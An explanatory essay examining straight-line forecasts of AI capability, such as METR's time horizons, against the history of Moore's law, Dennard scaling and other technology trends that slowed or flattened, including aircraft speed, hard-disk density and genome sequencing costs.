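# Extrapolating AI progress with straight lines: the Moore's law analogy and the question of a plateau

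## The argument from a straight line, and the terms it uses

Straight-line extrapolation is one of the most common ways to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster plots a measure of what AI systems can do against time, fits a straight line to the past values and extends it to predict future ones. The vertical axis is often logarithmic, which means that equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Supporters point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Critics answer that exponential growth always ends, and some add that language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, already improve only in small steps.

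AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an explainer for general readers last updated in March 2026, makes the analogy explicit. AI agents are language models that use tools and act over many steps. The explainer's chart uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to plot what METR calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled humans two hours, not to how long the model works alone. METR notes in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

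From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. AI Digest extends this line and projects tasks of one working day (8 hours) in 2027, one working week (40 hours) in 2028 and one working month (167 hours) in 2029. It finds "no evidence of plateauing". In 2024 and 2025 the horizon doubled every four months, a pace that would bring month-long tasks in 2027, but AI Digest has less confidence in a trend drawn from so little data. It also says on the same page that today's agents can do tasks of more than fourteen hours, which puts them ahead of the long-run line's eight-hour milestone for 2027.

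### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A measure of AI capability has risen at a steady rate.
2. Whatever caused the rise will persist.
3. So the measure will reach level X by date Y.
4. Level X matters in the world.

The claim of a steady rise is statistical, and anyone with the data can check it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. The arrival date is also a statistical claim, since it can be calculated from the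 rate if the rate is assumed to persist, and it is subject to the error in the fit.

However closely a line fits past data, the fit cannot show that the causes of the trend will persist. Past progress came from money, chips, data and research effort, and whether these keep growing depends on investors and physics. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely steepen the trend, while limits on the growth of compute (the computing power used for training) could flatten it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, though they count Moore's law among the related cases where the method did reasonably well. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers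 checked and revised it.

The last premise, that level X matters, is also a causal claim, this time about the capability's effects. It holds only if the measure tracks something outside the test and people put the capability to use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. On their account, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Naam disputes this premise in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he contends that the horizon charts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

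Kwa and colleagues give mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers noise in the data and choices of method, but not future changes in the trend or whether the results carry over to real tasks. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these last two, so the interval understates the uncertainty in the argument as a whole.

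### Growth and the axis

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, and the time it takes to multiply by two is the doubling time. If a quantity starts at y₀ and its doubling time is d, then after time t it stands at

y = y₀ × 2^(t/d).

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. An invented horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months shows the difference.

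| Months elapsed | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained since last row | log₂ of horizon | Gain in log₂ since last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 35 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Plotted in hours, these values lie almost flat at first and then shoot upwards. Plotted as logarithms they climb one step per row.

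By the same equation, a quantity now at y reaches X after d × log₂(X/y) months. OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. One working month is 10,020 minutes, roughly 91 times as long, so reaching it takes 6.5 doublings. A one-month horizon would arrive in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in mid-2027 if each takes four. Kwa and colleagues give a slightly later date, mid-2029, because they read it off the fitted line and o3 lies above that line. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives the end of 2029 for the slower rate and the end of 2027 for the faster one. Switching to the faster rate brings the date forward by one and a half to two years.

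The slope gets most of the attention because even a large error in the level changes the forecast fairly little. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, the forecast date would be just under two years later, assuming horizons double every seven months.

Equal multiplications cover equal distances on a logarithmic axis, but they need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

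The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Forecasters draw its trend line on an ordinary axis, not a logarithmic one. They state the trend in points per year instead of a doubling time, so a change of pace is a change in points per year.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used in training. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of an input reduces the error by the same fraction, and it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The formula does not include time, so using it to predict a date also requires a forecast of how fast the inputs will grow.

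### Slowing down and stopping

An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling, a value it approaches but never exceeds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates it with the total number of cases in an epidemic. Each patient infects others, and the count multiplies until most people have caught the disease. Then the virus runs short of new hosts and the count stops rising. In the standard form, the logistic curve (also called a sigmoid), the proportional growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the current value, K is the ceiling, and r is the rate at the start. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of K.

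Arguments about whether AI is "hitting a wall" tend to run together four outcomes:

- Faster growth: the doubling time shortens, or an index gains more points per year than before.
- Steady growth: the doubling time, or the number of points per year, stays the same.
- Slowdown: the quantity still rises, but at a lower rate than before.
- Plateau: the quantity stops rising, or nearly so.

A recent claim of faster growth concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that the line through the company's internal test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025, and estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* identifies the measure as the ECI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence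 that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The terms people most easily confuse are slowdown and plateau. If the time horizon went from doubling every four months back to doubling every seven, its yearly growth would fall from a factor of 8 to a factor of 3.3. That would be a real slowdown, but it would be far from a plateau because the time horizon would still more than triple each year. A forecast based on the seven-month line would still hold.

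The choice of axis causes a second confusion. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls from the beginning. By the inflection point it is half its initial value, but the monthly gain in absolute units is at its largest. Two people can therefore look at the same data and correctly report, in one case, a marked slowdown and, in the other, record gains. Anyone who claims that progress has slowed needs to specify the scale they are using.

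### Two meanings of "incremental"

Someone who calls the latest model an incremental improvement may mean that it moved an index only a little, or that it made little difference to their work. In the second sense, incremental gains are real improvements that seem small to the people using the system, whatever the index shows. A chart of the index can refute the first claim but is much weaker evidence against the second.

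In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) explains why doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labour to fix. Some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so doubling a model's 50% horizon may not help with them at all.

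In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities stayed on an exponential path, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A software engineer and an evaluation designer could fairly give opposite verdicts on the same models.

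A small rise on a chart can also have a large practical effect. Raising a success rate from 97% to 99% removes two out of three failures. For a firm that has been paying people to catch those failures, that may determine whether it uses the system at all.

### A slogan both sides can accept

The usual reply to an exponential chart is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that defends taking the AI trend seriously, grants that this is "technically true", because no process grows forever. But the reply does little to weaken the straight-line argument, because it doesn't specify when or at what level growth will flatten, and the argument requires only that the curve stay close to the line until it reaches level X.

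Much depends on the ceiling. If a two-hour horizon initially doubles every seven months and X is 167 hours, pure exponential growth reaches X in about 45 months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours reaches it five days later, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours about two months later. With a ceiling of 200 hours the delay is a year and a half, and with a ceiling of 100 hours the horizon never reaches X. The slogan is true of all four logistic curves, but only the last two would trouble someone who had planned around the straight line.

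So the dispute is about where the ceiling is and when the curve will start to bend towards it. The chart alone is a poor guide to either. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. It is better, as Astral Codex Ten argues, to model the process that generates the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how readily patients recover and how many people are susceptible can estimate the ceiling long before the growth in cases slows. Forecasters have only part of the equivalent knowledge for AI. They know what data centres cost, but nobody can say why scaling laws hold or whether they will continue to.

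The blog proposes Lindy's law for cases of complete ignorance. This is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the blog's version, a trend that has run for t years has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for at least s more. If the present era of AI is dated from 2019, t is about seven, so the era has even odds of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The result depends on the starting point chosen. The four-month doubling dates from 2024, so the same formula gives it roughly even odds of ending before 2030.

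## Moore's law: the forecast, what sustained it and where it slowed

Moore's law began with fewer data points than METR has for its time horizons. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it by a decade, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, a narrower measure than the number of transistors on a chip. Putting more components on one chip lowers the cost of each, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components in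 1975. That is almost exactly 2^16, or sixteen yearly doublings from the single transistor at the start of his chart in 1959. About six of those doublings had happened when he wrote, and the other ten were his forecast.

Moore's forecast was close. By 1975 Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) by Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chip patterns. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, so the number of components doubled about every 13 months rather than every 12, as Moore had forecast.

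### The revision of 1975

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), published ten years after the first forecast, split the growth since 1959 into three factors that multiply together. Chips had become larger, and manufacturers had learned to print finer lines on them. Moore credited the remainder to "cleverness", meaning circuit and device designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

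| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 |
| All three | 64,000 | 16.0 |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. But he thought better design could add at most another factor of four, because Intel's newest memory design already packed its cells so tightly that hardly any empty space remained. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore himself estimated that by the end of the decade the pace might be one doubling every two years.

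Microprocessors have followed roughly the two-year rate since the early 1970s, Mack writes, even though Intel dropped the memory design used as evidence for the forecast because it made too many errors. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 and over 5 billion for a server chip of 2014, which is 21 doublings in 43 years.

The revision makes a large difference over a decade. Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024 in ten years, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, the old line leads to about 67 million in 1985 and the new one to about 2 million. Anyone who had kept to the 1965 line would have been wrong by a factor of 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. Mollick (2006) cites the change of rate as one reason why the high praise for Moore's law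 fits poorly with its record.

### What kept the line straight

Engineers sustained the trend by replacing or supplementing each technique as it approached its limits. Mack lists several of the improvements. The share of working chips rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, grew larger. Over 35 years, the machines that print the circuits became 100 times as expensive but also 100 times as fast. When the next generation of these machines, due in 2004, ran more than a decade late, manufacturers printed the finest patterns in two passes. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how manufacturers switched in 2007 to new insulating materials, such as hafnium oxide, after the insulating layer inside the transistor became only a few atoms thick and began to leak.

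The industry also planned its research around the forecast. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how it did this through SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers that initially got half its funding from the US government. Chip makers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next generation of chips would need, agreed when each had to be ready, and put extra research into whatever looked likely to delay the schedule. Hundreds of scientists and engineers took part, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The 1994 roadmap assumed a new generation every three years, but the next one arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted a two-year cycle. Some in the industry repeatedly asked for a slower pace so that firms could earn back their investments, but any firm that slowed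 down risked falling behind its rivals.

Flamm, who as an official helped shape US policy towards the consortium, also credits growing worldwide competition for the faster pace, so it is uncertain how much the roadmap contributed. Still, when an entire industry uses a forecast as its timetable, the forecast helps bring about the result it predicts. That makes the chip record weaker evidence for extrapolation in general, because in most fields nobody is working to meet the forecast.

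Physical limits and cost eventually slowed the timetable. The 2015 roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would no longer be economical, MIT Technology Review reported. Intel had already delayed its next generation of chips and lengthened the interval between later ones, and the industry group was scrapping the roadmap. But manufacturers have packed transistors more densely since 2021, so the forecast of an end was premature.

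### The price of a constant rate

The steady doubling took a growing amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much, using a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

For Moore's law, they assumed a constant growth rate of about 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip firms and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay alone would not count as more research. Because the growth rate is fixed, any rise in the number of researchers implies a proportional fall in research productivity. They found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

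The size of the estimate depends on which firms are included, because Intel's budget dominates the data. The blog Nintil redid the calculation for 1995 to 2015 using only the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers. Their spending rose about fifteenfold, and the effective number of researchers about eightfold. Adjusting for general inflation instead of wages gave nearly the same result, so the blog concluded that the finding stands, despite its initial scepticism.

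How to interpret the growth in researchers is less settled. A commentary on an earlier draft, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. It argues that today's doubling, which takes chips from some 32 million times their 1970 density to 64 million times, is a vastly larger step than the first, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the straight line still needed an input that itself grew exponentially. An 18-fold rise over some four decades means that the number of researchers doubled about every ten years, and each doubling of researchers accompanied about five doublings of transistors.

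### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster and reduced the power each one used. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his co-authors worked out the general rule, now known as Dennard scaling. If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor and its operating voltage by a factor k, each transistor switches k times as fast and uses 1/k² as much power. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same. The energy for one operation, which is power divided by speed, falls by a factor of k³.

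With k at about 1.4, each generation brought twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and the chip as a whole ran no hotter.

The rule failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage if the transistor is to stay fast. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, place the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation of chips, with a supply of about 1 to 1.2 volts. Beyond that, lowering both voltages would have increased total power for the same performance. If engineers hold the voltage fixed and still raise the speed by a factor of k, power per unit of area grows by a factor of k², which doubles the heat with every generation. Chip makers avoided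 this by no longer raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. The Shape of Code dates the halt to 2007. Chip makers used the extra transistors to add processor cores, which help only when programmers can divide the work among them.

None of this surprised engineers. Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned the leakage limit, and a 1995 paper he co-wrote treated it at more length, as a forum comment titled *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out. Engineers were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around the limit. They found one for transistor counts but not for clock speed.

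### Several curves under one name

"Moore's law" therefore covers several quantities that rose together for about thirty years and then diverged. TSMC's published figures for its recent manufacturing processes show how far these quantities now are from the old rule. N5, N3E, N2P and A16 are TSMC's names for successive processes. N2, the base version of N2P, went into volume production in late 2025, and TSMC planned to have A16 ready for production in 2026.

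| | Dennard's rule, k = 1.4 | N3E over N5 | N2P over N3E | A16 over N2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 2× | 1.6× (logic only) | 1.2× (logic only), 1.15× (whole chip) | up to 1.10× (whole chip) |
| Speed gain | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8–10% |
| Power saving | 50% | over 30% | 36% | 15–20% |

Under Dennard's rule, a designer got more speed and lower power at the same time. By TSMC's figures, N2P gives either 18% more speed at the same power or 36% less power at the same speed.

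TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* describes an earlier era when transistor density doubled with every generation. By TSMC's figures, it now takes two steps, from N5 to N3E and from N3E to N2P, to multiply logic density by 1.9. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* puts the density gain from N3E to N2 at 15% for mixed designs. At that rate, with about three years between generations, density would take about fifteen years to double. That is a severe slowdown but not a plateau, and designers can still fit more transistors on a chip by making it larger.

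**Clock speed and single-thread speed.** Clock speed reached a plateau, but single-thread speed, the speed of a program that runs on one core, kept rising because engineers improved the design of the core. According to Nintil's figures, Intel's processors became 1.5 times as fast on a single thread between 2016 and 2020, a gain of about 11% a year. AMD's became six times as fast over the same years, but started from much further behind.

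**Energy per operation.** While Dennard scaling held, the work a chip did per joule doubled about every 18 months, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Dennard scaling*. A chip that does the same work with 36% less power does about 1.6 times as much per joule. That is a substantial gain, but Dennard scaling would have nearly tripled work per joule in one generation.

**Cost per transistor.** TechInsights reports that the cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year when density doubled with each generation. Mack's figures for the decade to 2015 imply a fall of about 17% a year, since the cost of each square centimetre of silicon rose by 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by 25%. Or-Bach, a chip company chief executive, claimed in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. He has since quoted a Google engineer who said the same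 at a 2023 conference and added that the cost had stayed flat since that generation. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* calculates that it is now rising at N2 and A16. These estimates conflict, and neither of the last two comes from a manufacturer's accounts. If they are right, the trend that has ended is the one closest to Moore's original chart, which showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least.

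A person who says that Moore's law ended around 2007 and one who says that it has only slowed may both have sound data, because they are looking at different curves.

### Testing the analogy with AI

The analogy with Moore's law is weak on measurement. Two engineers who count the transistors on the same chip will get the same number, but a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed. Fithian's re-analysis also found that equal multiplications of the horizon differ a great deal in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on how it is constructed. Still, the chip industry's measure was less fixed than it seems, because people moved to other curves even though they had a physical count. Moore plotted the cheapest chip in 1965 and the most complex one in 1975, and later writers counted only transistors. According to Mack, the meaning of the law changed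 repeatedly.

All the major chipmakers jointly planned the direction and pace of new manufacturing technology. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry that did this. They could do so because US law gave registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust rules. AI laboratories compete without a common timetable. Competition alone can keep up the pace, as it did when chip firms wanted to slow down but did not dare. But the chip industry's roadmap also listed technical obstacles in advance, and outsiders have no comparable list for AI.

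When Moore made his forecast, he had data for about six doublings and extended the trend by ten more. METR's seven-month trend from 2019 to 2025 contains about ten doublings, and the forecast of month-long tasks extends it by six or seven. By that measure the AI forecasters are more cautious than Moore was, so it is misleading to compare their seven years of data with the sixty years now available for Moore's law. But they have no equivalent of the later record, in which Moore's law continued after several of its causes had failed.

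Both trends depend on rising effort, but chip research took four decades to grow 18-fold, while the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown several-fold every year. An input that rises slowly can keep rising for a long time before it strains budgets. Slower improvement in chips need not by itself stop AI progress, because developers can buy more chips. The forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* makes this argument while conceding a "stark lack of progress" in transistor density. But buying more chips of nearly the same quality costs proportionally more money, which developers didn't have to spend when chips were improving quickly.

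The best evidence for the analogy is that informed people repeatedly predicted the end of the chip trend too early. They knew the physical limits and the next obstacle, but couldn't name the technique that would overcome it because nobody had developed it yet. Every method eventually reached its limits, yet the number of transistors kept growing exponentially for half a century. Pointing to an obstacle in AI, such as a shortage of training data, is therefore not enough to show that the overall trend will slow.

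People cite Moore's law because it lasted, and a trend that broke after five years would never have become famous, so its success is weak evidence that such trends usually last. A stronger objection to the analogy is that after 2007 transistor counts kept rising almost as fast as before, while the speed of ordinary programs, which many buyers had been paying for, grew far more slowly. An AI capability index could likewise keep rising while AI improves much more slowly at the work people want done.

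The defender's argument is stronger on whether AI progress will stop soon, and the critic's on what continued progress will be worth, but neither shows how fast progress will be. Within a decade of Moore's forecast, the doubling time had itself doubled. If the same happened to AI, and the time horizon took fourteen months to double instead of seven, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2032 instead of early 2029.

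## Technology curves that flattened, and curves wrongly expected to flatten

Transistor counts kept rising, though more slowly. In some other fields progress almost stopped, for reasons that forecasters need to distinguish. Engineers may reach a physical limit. Each improvement may cost more than the last until it is no longer worth the money. Buyers may have no use for further improvement. Or a technology may reach its limit before its intended successor is ready. Aircraft speed illustrates the first three reasons, and hard disks illustrate the fourth.

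### Aircraft speed

In February 1920 the official airspeed record was 275 km/h. By April 1939 a German Messerschmitt had raised it to 755 km/h, an average increase of 5.4% a year. All the record aircraft of those years had piston engines and propellers. A propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips approach the speed of sound, because shock waves form on them and drag rises steeply. In 2017 the fastest piston-engined aeroplane in level flight reached 855 km/h, only 13% more than the Messerschmitt 78 years earlier. Designers in the 1930s understood the problem, and engineers in Britain and Germany were running experimental jet engines by the end of 1937.

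Airliners stopped getting faster as the cost of extra speed rose. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h, a gain of 4% to 5% a year. Today's airliners are no faster than the 707. Near the speed of sound, each extra kilometre per hour takes more fuel than the one before. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with three or four times as many seats. Engineers could calculate the fuel bill in advance, but governments and airlines were much worse at judging how few passengers would pay it, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

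Military jet speeds rose much further. The first jet to hold the speed record reached 976 km/h in November 1945. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the governing body for air sports, certifies such records, and it lists 2,456 km/h for 1959 (FAI's *Joseph W. Rogers (USA)*) and 3,332 km/h for 1965 (FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)*). The record therefore grew 6.5% a year over two decades, but growth nearly stopped after that. A Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,529.56 km/h on 28 July 1976 (FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*), only 6% faster than the record of eleven years before, and no piloted jet has officially beaten it in the fifty years since.

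Astral Codex Ten attributes this last record to ramjets, which have no compressor and rely on forward speed to compress the incoming air. But the FAI files list the engines used for the 1959, 1965 and 1976 records as turbojets. The confusion may come from the SR-71's engine, which at high speed sent some air around the core and straight to the afterburner, somewhat like a ramjet.

The SR-71 had little speed left to gain. Its record flight reached 3.3 times the speed of sound, and *Aircraft Speed Records* explains that parts of its structure would start to fail at about 3.5. Slightly above that, shock waves from the nose would hit the engine housings and disrupt the engines. But faster engines existed. The X-15, a rocket plane carried aloft by a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA craft with an air-breathing engine exceeded 10,000 km/h in 2004. Nobody paid to turn either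 into an aircraft that could take off from a runway and do a regular job. Satellites had taken over much of the reconnaissance the SR-71 was designed for. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, according to FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016).

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the engine's top speed and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would fund the next step. The engineer's calculation looks feasible, but the economist's prediction would have been much harder to make in 1965, when the speed record had been rising for 45 years and both superpowers were funding faster aircraft. Someone who extended the jet trend from that year would have expected aircraft to pass orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, before 2000.

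### Stacked S-curves

The speeds of propeller aircraft and jets each levelled off, yet the overall airspeed record rose at a fairly even 5.7% a year from 1920 to 1965. In this pattern, called stacked S-curves, each technology follows its own S-curve and the record follows whichever technology is ahead at the time.

The arithmetic is simple if successors arrive regularly. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor m and reaches that ceiling T years after its predecessor reached its own. Over many generations, the record then grows each year by a factor of

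m^(1/T).

The jet speed record of 1965 was 4.4 times the propeller record of 1939, an average increase of 5.9% a year over 26 years (4.4^(1/26) ≈ 1.059). Over several generations, the slope depends only on how much better each successor is and how soon it matures, not on how fast each technology improved within its own lifetime.

A forecaster in 1939 who knew that propeller aircraft were near their top speed would have been wrong to predict a plateau for all aircraft, because jet engines came next. A forecaster in 1965 who extended the overall trend in aircraft speed would also have been wrong, because no further type of engine came into use. Extending a line across several technologies therefore means predicting that the next one will arrive on time, even if the forecaster has no particular technology in mind.

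### Hard disks and the late successor

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and engineers measure progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Areal density grew by nearly 40% a year for most of fifty years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves*. Since about 2010 it has grown by less than 10% a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

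Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016* gives hard drive density as 744 gigabits per square inch in 2011. StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* gives 1,130 to 1,150 for the largest drives of 2021, an increase of about 4% a year. At 40% a year, density would have reached about 21,500, nineteen times the actual figure.

Engineers had foreseen the limit. In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), Thompson and Best of IBM explained that designers quadruple density by halving every dimension, including the size of the magnetic grains. This cuts each grain's volume to an eighth, along with the magnetic energy that holds its direction. Below a diameter of about ten nanometres, ordinary heat can flip the grain and erase the data. Engineers call this the superparamagnetic limit.

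Thompson and Best expected trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten. They thought growth in storage density would slow substantially once density reached ten to a hundred times its level at the time, or roughly 100 to 1,000 gigabits per square inch. Growth slowed about ten years later, at a density within that range.

Thompson and Best's success is more impressive because similar predictions had a terrible record. They called past attempts to find the ultimate limit on storage density "dismal failures" and cited three, the highest of which put it at 130 megabits per square inch. Drives in 2000 had nearly a hundred times that density. They argued that earlier authors had mistaken engineering difficulties for limits, whereas their own limit came from thermodynamics. Even so, they didn't expect progress to end.

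The manufacturers knew about the limit too. Kryder (2006), then at the disk maker Seagate, said in his slides that the recording method just coming into use would reach its limit at 500 to 1,000 gigabits. His chart nevertheless gives a growth rate of 40% a year, relying on heat-assisted recording (HAMR) and other new methods to go further. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), another Seagate presentation, has much the same chart. Both versions mark an earlier predicted limit as "broken".

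Small grains stay stable if they are made of a material that is harder to magnetise, but then the write head cannot flip them. HAMR solves this by heating the spot with a laser, usually for less than a nanosecond, so that the head can write to it. Making this reliable in a product took decades. A 2008 chart described in DSHR's Blog (2016) showed HAMR taking over in 2009. In 2013 Seagate projected HAMR drives for 2014, and in 2016 it still planned to ship them the following year. According to the Computer History Museum, selected customers received samples to test in 2022.

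Forecasts that assumed heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) would arrive earlier were far too optimistic. In 2009 Kryder predicted that a small hard drive with two disks would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020 (The Register, 2014). A 2014 industry roadmap projected that density would grow 30% a year and that 100-terabyte drives would be possible by 2025 (AIwire, *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25*, 2014). In March 2026 Seagate's new HAMR drives held up to 44 terabytes on ten larger disks (Blocks and Files, *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler*, 2026).

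A few people expected the fall in storage costs to slow. DSHR's Blog (2013) had predicted this since before the 2011 floods in Thailand, which made disk prices spike. Many in the industry thought the spike was a temporary interruption and expected storage costs to resume falling at 30% to 40% a year.

Growth has picked up now that the successor has arrived. Seagate's 20-terabyte drive of 2021 held 2 terabytes per disk and its 2026 drive holds 4.4, a gain of about 17% a year. That is still less than half the old rate, and the schedule keeps slipping. Seagate had announced 50-terabyte drives for 2026 but now aims for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026). The apparent end of an S-curve in 2015 was at least partly a long gap between two S-curves.

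### Sequencing, where the successor came early

The cost of reading a human genome fell faster once a much better technology arrived. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked this cost since 2001 at the centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, it fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $3 million in January 2008, halving about every 15 months. Then the centres switched to machines that read vast numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and within the same year the cost fell to about $750,000.

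By late 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome was just under $8,000, having halved about every five months since the start of 2008. It then halved only every 2.7 years, reaching about $500 in 2022. Extending the 2008–2011 trend line would have predicted a cost of less than a cent by then.

The cause of this slowdown is less clear than in the other cases. Switching machines produced a one-off gain, so some slowing was predictable. One manufacturer, Illumina, also came to dominate the market, which may have weakened the pressure to cut prices. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, but a manufacturer's price may not cover the same costs as the NHGRI series.

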